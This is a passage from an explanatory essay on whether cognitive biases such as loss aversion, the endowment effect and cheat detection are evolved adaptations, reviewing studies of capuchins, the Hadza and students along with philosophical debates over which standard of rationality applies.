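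The endowment effect also appears in childhood. Lakshminaryanan, Chen and Santos (2008), in *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys*, describe a study in which children aged 6, 8 and 10 were reluctant to swap a toy for one of equal value. There is also good evidence from different countries. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues largely replicated, in 19 countries, the choices between gambles on which the theory of loss aversion rests. But all of those countries have shops and money, and six-year-olds have already learned a lot about what belongs to them, so neither finding rules out learning as the cause.

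### Monkeys that trade

Chen and colleagues taught capuchins, a kind of South American monkey, to exchange metal discs for pieces of apple. The monkeys had been born in captivity and had never traded before. On each turn, a monkey could give its disc to a person who showed it one piece of apple or to a person who showed it two. The three experiments differed in what the monkey then received. Five monkeys took part, and the percentages cover each monkey's last 60 trades, after its choices had settled.

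| Person showing one piece gave | Person showing two pieces gave | Monkeys' preference |
|---|---|---|
| One | One or two, with equal chances | Two pieces shown, 87% |
| One or two, with equal chances | One or two, with equal chances | One piece shown, 71% |
| One | One | One piece shown, 79% |

The monkeys preferred the better deal when there was one. When the two deals were equally good, they avoided the person who sometimes or always took a piece away. To show that losses affected the monkeys more than gains, Chen and colleagues compared this preference in two cases. Let G be the attraction of a certain bonus and L the aversion to a certain loss. When both people gambled, the person who showed one piece added a piece half the time and the other person took one away half the time, so the preference for the first person reflected (G + L)/2. When both always gave one piece, the preference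 reflected only L. It was stronger in the second case, at 79 per cent compared with 71 per cent, so L is greater than (G + L)/2, and therefore greater than G.

This is weak evidence for loss aversion in the strict sense. The gap was only eight percentage points, and it was statistically significant for the five monkeys together but not for any one of them. The calculation also assumes that a 50% chance of a loss has half the effect of a certain loss. Before they faced the certain loss, the monkeys had practised avoiding the person who showed two pieces, which may have strengthened their preference.

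Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008) ran three experiments with monkeys and humans and attributed the original results to delay rather than loss aversion. They argued that the monkeys preferred whichever option brought food sooner. The difference in delay is easiest to see when both experimenters always gave one piece, since one had to remove a piece first while the other could hand over the dish at once.

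A later experiment found that capuchins took more risks when the options looked like losses than when they looked like gains, as people often do. But Paglieri, Addessi and colleagues (2014) report in *Nonhuman gamblers* that Silberberg and others found no such effect when they put adult humans through the same procedure. If the procedure can't detect the bias in humans, it is doubtful that it measures the same bias in monkeys. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the repetitive trading may have bored or embarrassed the adults.

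The evidence that capuchins show an endowment effect is stronger. Lakshminaryanan and colleagues first found a fruit and a cereal that each monkey liked equally. They then gave the monkeys 12 pieces of one food and offered to swap them for the other. The monkeys swapped only 1.7 per cent of their fruit and 15 per cent of their cereal. They understood that they could trade food, because they gave up more than 80 per cent of either one for a marshmallow treat. Adding an oat to compensate them for the effort of trading made little difference, but the oat was based on what a monkey wanted for handing over a metal disc, and handing over food may take more self-control. To test whether impatience explained the result, the researchers also gave the monkeys almonds in their shells and offered shelled ones, which are quicker to eat. Four of the five monkeys kept nearly all their almonds, but the fifth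 swapped every one.

Chen and colleagues argue that a trait shared by humans and capuchins is more likely to have evolved once, in a common ancestor, than twice. If so, the apes descended from that ancestor should usually have it too. Apicella and colleagues report that experiments on great apes found an endowment effect for food in every species except orang-utans, which are much more closely related to humans than capuchins are. Attitudes to risk vary even more. *Rationality and cognitive bias in captive gorillas’ and orang-utans’ economic decision-making* lists studies in which rhesus monkeys, chimpanzees and bonobos each sought risk in some experiments and avoided it in others. In *An asymmetry of treatment between lotteries involving gains and losses*, two rhesus monkeys strongly preferred risk for losses and were cautious or neutral about gains, whereas several earlier studies had found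 that rhesus monkeys sought risk for gains.

Differences in method probably explain much of this variation. In *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, D’Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025) tested 12 capuchins for a different effect, in which some animals don't prefer a favourite food plus a less-liked one to the favourite food alone, although the combination contains more to eat. When the monkeys liked the extra food much less and the next choice came 10 seconds later, 8 of the 12 showed no clear preference. With a 30-second wait, 5 showed none, and when the extra food was also better, all 12 had a clear preference. Monkeys with less time before the next choice may have had good reason not to spend it eating food they hardly liked. The study didn't test loss aversion, but it supports Silberberg's point that a difference of a few seconds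 can make a monkey's choices look irrational.

### Hunter-gatherers who swap

The Hadza of northern Tanzania hunt, gather and share almost all their food. Few outsiders visit most of their camps, but tourists often come to those near the village of Mangola, where the Hadza sell them bows and arrows. In 2010, Apicella and colleagues gave 91 Hadza adults a packet of biscuits and offered to swap it for a different packet, then did the same with cigarette lighters. Because the researchers assigned the items at random, about half the participants should have wanted to swap, whatever their tastes.

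People in the isolated camps swapped 53 per cent of the time, so they showed no endowment effect. Those near Mangola swapped only 25 per cent of the time. Migration towards the tourists by Hadza who were attached to their possessions seems unlikely to explain the gap. The camps near Mangola had very few social ties to those across the lake, which suggests that few people had moved between them. Within each region, distance from the village also didn't affect how often people swapped. The researchers can't say what caused the gap, because the people near Mangola had met new goods and Western visitors as well as markets.

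The study by Apicella and colleagues is the best evidence against the view that the endowment effect is a human universal. It covers only eight camps and doesn't test loss aversion in gambles, but it fits an explanation they cite, in which people refuse to trade because they fear getting a bad price, a fear that requires some idea of prices. The effect may also fade with enough experience, since in 2003 John List found none among experienced sports card traders.

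Apicella and colleagues offer two ways to reconcile their result with the monkey studies. The monkeys had learned to trade in a laboratory, so they may have acquired the bias in the same way as the Hadza near Mangola. Or the bias may be ancient, and the isolated Hadza's culture of sharing may suppress it. A Hadza who owns two knives can expect someone to ask for one. But if human ancestors lived as the isolated Hadza do, sharing would have suppressed the bias in them too, and selection can't favour a tendency that never affects behaviour. The bias would then have to be a relic of a much earlier time.

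### When a forager should gamble

Some choices that look like loss aversion may be sensible responses to need. A forager who needs 10 units of food to survive the night should refuse a sure 8 for an even chance of 16 or nothing, although both options average 8. If the forager needed only 6 units, the sure 8 would be enough and gambling would halve the chance of survival. In both cases, the best choice is the option most likely to meet the need. Biologists call this risk-sensitive foraging.

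A rule based on need can produce behaviour that looks like a dislike of losses. Suppose a woman has 12 units of food in store and needs 10 to survive, and someone offers her an even chance of winning 20 or losing 4. She would end up with either 32 units or 8, so accepting would halve her chance of survival, and she should refuse. If she had 30 units, she should accept, because she would have enough either way. A fixed dislike of losses would affect her choice in both situations, but the rule should matter only when her store is close to what she needs.

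Some animals behave as the rule predicts. In 1990, Thomas Caraco and colleagues found that yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds, preferred a variable supply of seeds when it was cold and a steady one when it was warm. Later reviews found that many other animals don't switch in this way.

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby apply the rule to a well-known problem. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both would save 200 on average, and 72 per cent chose the certain one. Other students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people were certain to die, and under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die. Of these students,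 78 per cent chose the gamble.

Cosmides and Tooby think that people choose with a minimum number of lives in mind, and that reading about deaths raises this number. The certain programme always meets a minimum of 150 but never meets one of 300, which the gamble has a one-third chance of meeting. They cite experiments in which participants who knew how much they needed took the riskier option when the need was above the average outcome and the safer one when it was below. In 2012, Sandeep Mishra and Laurence Fiddick reported that the wording of the disease problem changes the minimum people have in mind.

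This explains the pattern of choices, but people still set two different minimums for the same disease depending on the wording, which the facts don't justify. Another explanation is that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain programme better than the stated number implies. In 2014, David Mandel found that the effect disappeared when the problem specified exact numbers, although other researchers dispute this. People can also respond sensibly to a stated target by reasoning about it, without an evolved foraging rule. Need doesn't explain why people are reluctant to give up mugs they have been given.

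### Catching cheats

Few people solve Wason's card task when the rule is about vowels and even numbers, but they do much better when the rule is about cheating. Suppose the rule is "if you borrow my car, you must fill the tank", and four cards describe four people: one who borrowed the car, one who didn't, one who filled the tank and one who didn't. Between 65 and 80 per cent of people correctly check the one who borrowed the car and the one who didn't fill the tank. With rules such as "if a bird is a swan, it is white", fewer than 25 per cent choose correctly.

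Cosmides argued in 1989 that the mind has a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats. Her argument starts from models of cooperation between unrelated people, in which individuals who help everyone lose out to those who never return favours, but individuals who help only those who help back can prosper. Helping selectively requires an ability to spot anyone who takes a benefit without meeting its requirement.

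People did well even with rules from an invented tribe, so familiarity with the rules isn't enough to explain the results. Skill at logic doesn't explain them either. Cosmides reversed some of the rules, as in "if you fill the tank, you may borrow the car". Logically, the cards to check are now those for the person who filled the tank and the person who didn't borrow the car. Most people still checked the possible cheats, the person who borrowed the car and the person who didn't fill the tank. The theory had predicted this mistake, which makes it some of the best evidence in the field.

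Results from other tests also fit the theory fairly well. In 2002, Lawrence Sugiyama and colleagues found that the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, spotted cheats about as well as Harvard students. Valerie Stone and colleagues studied a man with brain damage who solved about 70 per cent of problems about safety precautions but only 39 per cent of those about cheating. This suggests that different parts of the brain handle the two kinds of problem, but learning can also produce such a separation. Some stroke patients can no longer read but can still speak, and reading is too recent for a mechanism for it to have evolved.

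In 1996, Paul Harris and María Núñez found that three- and four-year-olds could pick out a child who was breaking a rule such as having to wear an apron to paint. This rule involves no exchange of favours, so the children may have been using a general understanding of permission. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had proposed in 1985 that adults learn such an understanding from everyday life and use it to solve these tasks.

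Dan Sperber and Vittorio Girotto object that the card task is a poor way to study cheat detection. In 1995, with Francesco Cara, they argued that people choose the cards that seem relevant to the rule as they understand it. By changing which cards seemed relevant, they got more than half of participants to choose correctly with rules unrelated to exchange. In 2002, Sperber and Girotto added that many of the cheating problems only require people to recognise members of a category. For example, a ticket inspector looking for people travelling without a ticket needs no special reasoning to check passengers and people without tickets.

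Cosmides and Tooby reply that people are much worse at checking for violations when a violation would be an innocent mistake, even though the cards to check are the same. That is hard to explain if people are only sorting cards into categories. But people may also see less reason to check for innocent mistakes, as Sperber and Girotto's account would suggest. The experiments show that people are good at noticing possible cheats, but not whether they do so with a specialised mechanism or by applying what they know about other people's motives.

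### Objections to each premise

The most famous objection is to the premise that selection shaped the tendency. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that biologists invented a use for every trait and, when one explanation failed, invented another. They compared many traits to spandrels, the tapering triangular spaces that form as a by-product wherever a dome rests on rounded arches. The spandrels of St Mark's in Venice are decorated so well that a visitor might think the building was designed to display them.

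Defenders reply that they test their stories, and the reversed rules about cheating are a good example. But many tests show only that a bias exists. Selection is one of several possible reasons why men in the error management studies overestimated women's interest. Selection can also leave flaws in place, as in the eye, where nerve fibres run in front of the retina and leave a blind spot where they exit. Haselton and colleagues cite this case but argue that such flaws are rare or minor in systems that otherwise work well.

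In *Adapting Minds* (2005), the philosopher David Buller challenged the premise that a tendency worked because of features of past environments. He argued that nobody knows enough about ancestral life to say which problems our ancestors faced. Those problems also depended on our ancestors' minds. For example, only creatures that already exchange favours need to detect cheats. A researcher who wants to deduce the mind from its problems must therefore first know a lot about the mind.

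Tooby and Cosmides answer that some facts about the past are certain, such as that our ancestors had predators, helpless infants and an uncertain food supply. These facts are enough to explain why animals might learn to fear snakes quickly. They are much less useful for a theory that depends on amounts, such as how much more an ancestral man lost by missing a woman's interest than by imagining interest that wasn't there.

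Buller also doubts that human minds stopped evolving when farming began. Some populations evolved the ability to digest milk as adults within the last 10,000 years. If selection has also adjusted people's judgement over that period, some mismatches may no longer exist. Evolutionary psychologists reply that a complex mechanism depends on many genes and takes far longer to evolve than a change in one enzyme. But small changes, such as in how readily people trust strangers, might not take so long.

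In 2020, the philosopher Subrena Smith asked how anyone could know that the mechanism people rely on today is the one that selection favoured. Researchers would have to show that the present mechanism descends from an ancestral one, that the two work in the same way, and that selection favoured the ancestral one for doing the job the present one does. Smith doubts that researchers can show this, because minds leave no fossils.

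Biologists know what the heart is for without fossil hearts, partly because they can study hearts in thousands of species. Researchers can make similar comparisons for some tendencies of judgement, and have tested monkeys for the fear of snakes and the expectation of streaks. Comparison is much harder for the way people use rules like the one about the car to keep track of favours, because no other living species makes such rules. Smith's objection is therefore strongest against claims about abilities that only humans have.

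### What rival explanations predict

An evolutionary explanation also has to do better than its rivals, which predict different things about when a bias should grow or shrink.

| Explanation | When the bias should change |
|---|---|
| Adaptation to a past problem | When people see signs of that problem, even if the present stakes stay the same |
| The way neural networks work | When the information reaches people in a different form |
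| Culture | When people grow up with different customs or institutions |
| Sensible use of limited effort | When the stakes rise or thinking becomes easier |
| Noise in memory | When people remember less reliably |

Korteling, Brouwer and Toet (2018), in *A Neural Network Framework for Cognitive Bias*, attribute many biases to features that all neural networks share, such as linking things that occur together and retaining information that would be better ignored. The brain first had to handle perception and movement, and it uses the same mechanisms for statistical reasoning. On this view, a bias could exist without ever having been useful. For example, people will go to more trouble to save 1 euro on a 5-euro item than 5 euros on a 1,000-euro item, perhaps because the brain judges prices by relative differences, as the senses do with what they detect.

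Korteling and colleagues note that some computer networks have also picked up human stereotypes. But those programs learned from text that people wrote, so their stereotypes are at least as good evidence for a cultural origin as for a limit of neural networks. Korteling and colleagues also think evolutionary explanations work for many social biases but for few purely intellectual ones. Haselton and colleagues would deny that neural and evolutionary explanations always compete, because explaining how the brain produces a bias today doesn't explain why selection built the brain that way.

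A cultural explanation fits the Hadza results best. Any bias that disappears when people have more to gain can be explained as a sensible use of limited effort. In the Zurich experiment on unequal stakes, people's guesses changed with the money and not with the mention of a hidden agent, the opposite of what one would expect from an adaptation to hidden enemies.

Noise can produce a systematic bias even if it is completely random. In 2014, Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed that people judge how likely something is by counting examples in memory, and that they misread each example with a small probability, d. If the true probability is p, the average judgement is

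p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × d

With d at 10 per cent, the model predicts that people will judge a 5 per cent chance to be 14 per cent and a 90 per cent chance to be 82 per cent. This may partly explain why people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. The model also predicts that the errors will cancel out when people's judgements are combined in certain ways, and Costello and Watts found that they did.

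Noise in memory pulls judgements of probability towards 50 per cent, whichever error does more harm, whereas error management theory predicts a pull towards the safer error at any probability. Both theories therefore predict that people will overestimate unlikely dangers, but they disagree about likely ones. If the true chance of an attack is 60 per cent, people with this much noise in their memories will estimate 58 per cent on average, while people with an evolved bias towards caution should estimate more than 60.

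## Whether an adaptive error is still an error

Even if people expect streaks because their ancestors' food grew in clumps, someone who expects a streak in a fair lottery is still wrong about the lottery. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby nevertheless argue that psychologists who call evolved tendencies irrational are judging the mind by the wrong standard.

### Judging the mind by ancestral problems

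Their argument has three steps:

1. A choice or a way of thinking is rational when it is well designed for reaching a goal, and nothing is rational apart from some goal.
2. Natural selection designed the mechanisms of the human mind to solve problems that our hunter-gatherer ancestors met again and again.
3. The right standard for a mechanism is therefore how well it solves the problem it evolved for. Logic, probability theory and economics are recent tools for other goals, such as doing science and understanding markets, and they played no part in shaping the mind.

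Cosmides and Tooby support their definition of rationality with examples. Eating charcoal is irrational for someone who is hungry but rational for someone who has just swallowed poison. Zigzagging is a bad way to reach a town but a good way to escape a predator. But in each example, the goal belongs to a person. A brain mechanism, like the heart, can have a function without having goals, so it may suit its function perfectly while the person who relies on it chooses badly. The definition also fits choices better than beliefs. Someone who thinks a shop is open despite a "closed" sign on the door has misjudged the evidence, whatever their goal is.

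The claim about natural selection is well supported for colour vision but poorly supported for many rules of judgement, as the dispute over loss aversion shows. Even where the claim is true, a mechanism's origin doesn't settle how to judge its present use. A pilot in cloud can wrongly believe the wings are level even if the inner ear is working just as it did for ancestors who walked everywhere. Cosmides and Tooby accept that logic and probability theory are useful for new problems. A patient interpreting a test result faces such a problem, so she has good reason to use them.

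Cosmides and Tooby also rely on probability theory. They imagine someone in an orchard who sees 50 trees with red fruit, 5 of them apple trees, and correctly judges that 5 in 50 trees with red fruit are apple trees. They present this as good reasoning because it gives the answer that probability theory requires.

Their approach does explain some behaviour that looks foolish. In economic experiments, many people share money with strangers even after the experimenter tells them they will never deal with each other again. In 2011, Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow, Cosmides and Tooby simulated the evolution of such generosity. Some simulated individuals estimated perfectly how likely they were to meet a partner again. Selection still favoured individuals who cooperated 70 to 90 per cent of the time when they rationally believed they would not meet the partner again.

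Suppose that helping a stranger means losing 1 unit, and that refusing someone who would have become a regular partner means losing 10. If there is a 20 per cent chance of meeting again, refusing loses 2 units on average, so helping has the higher expected value and is also rational by the older standard. The two standards differ over a participant who is certain that there will be no second meeting, cares only about money and shares it anyway. That generosity may come from a well-designed disposition, but it works against the participant's own goal.

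### Credit for the design and credit for the person

In *Can evolution get us off the hook?*, Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014) object that defenders of human rationality often give people credit that belongs to evolution. They contrast this with the case of a driver who fastens a seat belt without expecting to crash, because the belt is a small nuisance and going through the windscreen is a disaster. This driver has weighed the two possible errors, at least roughly, and deserves to be called rational.

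Some people believe that black cats bring bad luck. Selection may have favoured a mind that sees too many causes, because missing a real one did more harm than imagining a false one. The calculation has the same form as the driver's, but the believer did not make it. Natural selection did the equivalent over many generations and left the believer with a false belief. Boudry and colleagues conclude that people earn no credit for a well-designed mechanism, just as a spider earns none for the geometry of its web. Nor does the design excuse a belief that is irrational on other grounds. A mechanism is not defective because it works badly at a task it did not evolve for, but a person can still be at fault for relying on it for that task.

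Boudry and colleagues add that some behaviour is neither rational nor irrational. A baseball fielder can catch a high ball by running to keep the angle of gaze constant, yet most fielders don't know that they do this, and they are bad at predicting where a ball will land when standing still. Boudry and colleagues think that fully rational behaviour requires some grasp of one's goal and of why the method might work.

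That condition can be too strict if it requires knowing how the method works. A nurse who senses an infection may be unable to name the cues she uses, but if she knows her hunches have usually proved right, she has a good reason to call a doctor. The condition should require only evidence for trusting the method, which the believer in black cats lacks.

### When fitness and personal goals conflict

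Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, raise a different objection: people's own goals sometimes differ from what would spread their genes. Contraception is their clearest example. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but couples who use contraception satisfy the desire without having children. Natural selection can also favour acts that harm the individual. Boudry and colleagues mention the honeybee, which dies when it stings but protects a hive full of close relatives.

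The conflict also appears in laboratory tasks. Suppose a light comes on at random, on the left 70 per cent of the time and otherwise on the right, and a volunteer wins money for each correct guess. Always guessing left wins 70 per cent of the time. But people, like rats, often guess left only about 70 per cent of the time, which lowers their success rate to 58 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Stanovich and West cite an argument by Gigerenzer that selection could have favoured this habit.

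Splitting choices in proportion to rewards can make sense when animals compete for food. Suppose 100 animals feed at two patches, one with 70 units of food and one with 30. If they all go to the richer patch, each gets 0.7 units, and an animal that switched to the other would get all 30. If 70 go to the richer patch and 30 to the other, each gets 1 unit and none can do better by moving. The volunteer doesn't have to share the winnings, so the same habit loses money.

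In *Reversing figure and ground in the rationality debate*, a reply to Stanovich and West, DeKay, Haselton and Kirkpatrick argue that human inferences evolved to be adaptive rather than logical, and that this predicts where people will go wrong in laboratory tasks. The prediction may be right, but it explains the errors without showing that they are not errors, because a volunteer who wants the money still has a reason to guess left every time.

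Some standards of rationality depend only on a person's own preferences. They avoid the objection, which Cosmides and Tooby could make to Stanovich and West, that the economist's standard merely replaces one outside standard with another. In a commentary included in Chater and colleagues, Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford describe someone who prefers coffee to tea, tea to milk, and milk to coffee. A trader can swap this person's coffee for milk, the milk for tea, and the tea for coffee, charging 10 cents each time. The person ends up with coffee again and 30 cents less, and the trader can start over. Most people would notice and stop, but to stop they must change a preference, which amounts to admitting that something was wrong with their original preferences.

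### Linda and the dispute over norms

Psychologists argued about the same issue in the 1990s without starting from evolution. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. In one version, 85 per cent of people rated "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

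probability of A and B ≤ probability of A

Gigerenzer objected that "probable" can also mean plausible, and that people reasonably assume an experimenter who describes Linda at such length wants them to use the description. They may also take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist. His more radical objection relied on frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something happens in a large class of cases. On that view, a single woman has no probability of being a bank teller, so no answer about her can break the rules of probability. Gigerenzer also claimed that such errors disappear when people judge frequencies.

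Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that Gigerenzer had attacked a position they did not hold. Only two of the 12 biases in their 1974 article concerned the probability of single events. They also thought it absurd to hold such judgements to no standard at all. Someone who gives both an event and its opposite a 99 per cent chance has made a mistake. A patient whose surgeon is "99 per cent confident" would be justifiably upset to learn that the surgeon is right only 75 per cent of the time at that level of confidence.

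Ambiguous wording explains only part of the Linda result. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the first statement to say that Linda is a bank teller whether or not she is a feminist, the share of people making the error fell from 85 to 57 per cent. Most people also preferred to bet on her being a feminist bank teller, although that bet can't win unless a bet on her being a bank teller would win too. This is a bad choice for anyone who wants to win, whatever they mean by "probable".

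Kahneman and Tversky also tested the claim about frequencies by asking students how many of 1,000 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Of the students who judged both, 64 per cent followed the rule. But when separate groups each judged only one category, the typical estimate was 13 to 20 for bank tellers and more than 50 for feminist bank tellers. Counts seem to help mainly by letting people see that one group is part of the other, which also best explains why natural frequencies help with medical tests.

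Learning frequencies from individual cases doesn't always prevent errors, either. Kahneman and Tversky cite an experiment in which volunteers diagnosed 250 patients, one at a time, and learned after each whether they were right. One disease was three times as common as the other. When asked afterwards how often patients with each symptom had the rare disease, the volunteers answered as if the two diseases were equally common.

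In a reply the same year, Gigerenzer complained that heuristics such as representativeness are too vague to explain anything, because Kahneman and Tversky never stated exactly how they work or when people use them. Kahneman and Tversky answered that researchers can measure resemblance without a theory of it. In their studies, one group ranked occupations by how well a person fitted the stereotype of each, another ranked them by how likely the person was to have each one, and the two rankings were nearly identical. This supports the idea that people judge probability by resemblance. But researchers still can't predict from it which problems people will judge this way, so Gigerenzer's complaint remains partly justified.

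Stanovich and West tried to settle which answer is right by comparing the test scores of the students who gave each one. Of 150 students, the 121 who made the Linda error scored on average 82 points lower on the SAT, an American university admission test, than the 29 who avoided it. If the error came from a subtle reading of the question, one might expect stronger students to make it more often. But on problems like the one at Harvard Medical School, where the correct answer is about 2 per cent, students who answered above 90 per cent scored higher than those who answered below 10 per cent. Test scores are therefore weak evidence about which standard is correct.

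### How much the two sides agree

Samuels and colleagues argue that the two sides largely agree once one separates their central claims from their rhetoric. Kahneman and Tversky's central claim is that people make systematic errors on many probability problems, often because they use heuristics. This is compatible with the evolutionary psychologists' central claim that people do well on many other problems, often because they have mechanisms suited to those problems.

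The best evidence that the two sides agree comes from the evolutionary psychologists' own work. Gigerenzer has taught doctors to turn percentages into natural frequencies to improve their diagnoses. The method could help only if some of their earlier answers were wrong. Kahneman and Tversky never denied that people often judge well, and in 1983 they reported that asking for counts reduces errors like the one in the Linda problem.

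This reconciliation leaves three disputes unresolved. The first is whether heuristics such as representativeness are precise enough to count as explanations. The second is whether a problem such as the one about engineers and lawyers has a single right answer, since there may be several reasonable ways to apply probability theory to it. The third is whether single events have probabilities at all. Samuels and colleagues point out that if they don't, people should be as baffled by a question about Linda's probability as by the question "Is Linda taller than?" Instead, people give numbers, and those numbers are skewed in the same direction. Frequentism therefore doesn't show that their reasoning is sound, and it offers little help to a patient deciding about a single operation.

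Their case that the two sides agree is weaker on the choice of standard for rationality. They say that the two sides don't disagree about how well mechanisms handle the inputs they evolved for, because Kahneman and Tversky never studied this. But the fact that Kahneman and Tversky didn't study it doesn't show that they accepted it as the standard. Cosmides and Tooby hold that rationality means success with those inputs, while Kahneman and Tversky compared people's judgements with facts and with the rules of probability.

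### Does selection favour true beliefs?

The choice of standard would matter less if selection reliably produced true beliefs, because fitness and truth would then seldom conflict. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested something similar in 1969 when he remarked that creatures who are always wrong about what to expect tend to die before they reproduce. Stephen Stich argued in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) that such selection does not guarantee good reasoning.

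Stich gives several reasons why evolution might not produce accurate reasoning. Selection is only one cause of evolution, and chance can spread inferior traits, especially in small populations. A more accurate way of reasoning may also take too much time, energy or brain tissue to be worth having. Finally, an animal that infers danger from the slightest sign will have more false beliefs than a less nervous one, and may leave more descendants. This last reason is weaker, because an animal can be cautious without holding a false belief. Stich shows that selection need not favour true beliefs, but not how often it has favoured false ones.

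In 2009, Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett looked for actual cases of false beliefs that had been useful regularly rather than by luck, that did more than a cautious policy of action would do, and that were useful in themselves rather than as by-products of a useful system. They considered delusions, religious beliefs and several kinds of self-deception. Only positive illusions, such as an inflated view of one's own abilities and prospects, met all their conditions. Even this case is uncertain, because there is evidence that optimists sometimes take fewer precautions.

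In 2021, Chetan Prakash, Donald Hoffman and colleagues published a mathematical argument for the opposite view, the "fitness beats truth" theorem. It compares two strategies for an animal choosing between options. With the truth strategy, the animal estimates the most likely state of the world behind each thing it perceives, then picks the option whose state would be best for its fitness. With the fitness strategy, it picks the option with the highest expected fitness benefit, without estimating which state is most likely.

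Suppose red berries are ripe 60 per cent of the time, when they are worth 5 units, and poisonous 40 per cent of the time, when they do 20 units of harm. Green berries are always worth 1. The truth strategy classes red berries as ripe, because that is most likely, and eats them, losing 5 units on average (0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20). The fitness strategy eats green berries and gains 1. Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues prove that if every way of assigning benefits and starting probabilities to states of the world is equally likely, the probability that the fitness strategy strictly beats the truth strategy is at least

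(n − 3) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of different things the animal can perceive. With 5 possible perceptions this is 50 per cent, and with 101 it is 98 per cent. Hoffman concludes that our perceptions are like the icons on a computer screen, which are useful without resembling what goes on inside the machine.

The theorem is correct, but the truth strategy is easy to beat because it ignores the 40 per cent chance of poison once it has decided that ripe is more likely. An animal that kept the accurate belief "60 per cent ripe, 40 per cent poisonous" and multiplied each probability by its payoff would eat the green berries too, and do as well as the fitness strategy. So the theorem shows the danger of acting on a single best guess, not of having accurate beliefs.

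Critics have also questioned the assumption that all assignments of benefits are equally likely, since real benefits follow patterns in the world. In 2019, the philosopher Manolo Martínez argued that animals that have to combine several sources of information to find out what is useful will do best by first working out what is there. In 2022, Marlene Berke and colleagues similarly found that simulated creatures with changing goals evolved accurate perception when one perceptual system had to serve many goals. Someone who knows where the river is can use that to drink, fish, hide or cross, whereas a false belief that helps with one of these tasks is likely to hinder another. This is a good reason to expect people's beliefs about ordinary matters such as rivers to be mostly true, but a weaker reason to expect the same of beliefs they seldom act on, such as how they compare with the average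 driver.

### An unfair test and a tendency that once paid

People who defend a supposed error usually offer one of two excuses, which Boudry and colleagues think the literature has failed to distinguish. One is that the test was unfair. Doctors who ignore the base rate in a laboratory puzzle may be applying a sensible habit, because real patients see a doctor when they have symptoms and so are not a random sample of the population. *Cognitive Illusion Controversy* therefore argues that researchers should study judgement under conditions representative of those in which people normally use it.

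The other excuse for such an error is that the tendency behind it was once useful. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 1997 that the gambler's fallacy is rarely a fallacy outside casinos, since many natural events become more likely the longer they have not happened. After five days of rain, for example, a dry spell may well be due. Boudry and colleagues answer that it is still a fallacy in a world that has casinos. They would forgive someone who expects patterns from an unfamiliar machine, but an experienced roulette player has all the evidence needed to know that past spins don't affect the next one.

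An unfair test is the only excuse that clears the reasoner, because it is the only one that means there was no error. A doctor who assumes that patients have symptoms has given a sound answer to a different question. The roulette player understood the question and got it wrong, and the evolutionary history of the mind explains the mistake but doesn't make the answer right. In the same way, a bookkeeper whose method suited last year's tax law will still get this year's return wrong if the law has changed.

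One way to test an excuse for an error is to remove the unfair part of the problem and see whether people's answers change. Clearer wording of the Linda problem removed about a third of the errors, so ambiguity may excuse the people who made those, but it doesn't excuse most of the others.

Percentages are a harder case, because it makes little sense to blame people for failing to do what they can't. A woman who never learned to combine percentages may not be to blame for misreading a positive screening test, but her answer is still wrong.
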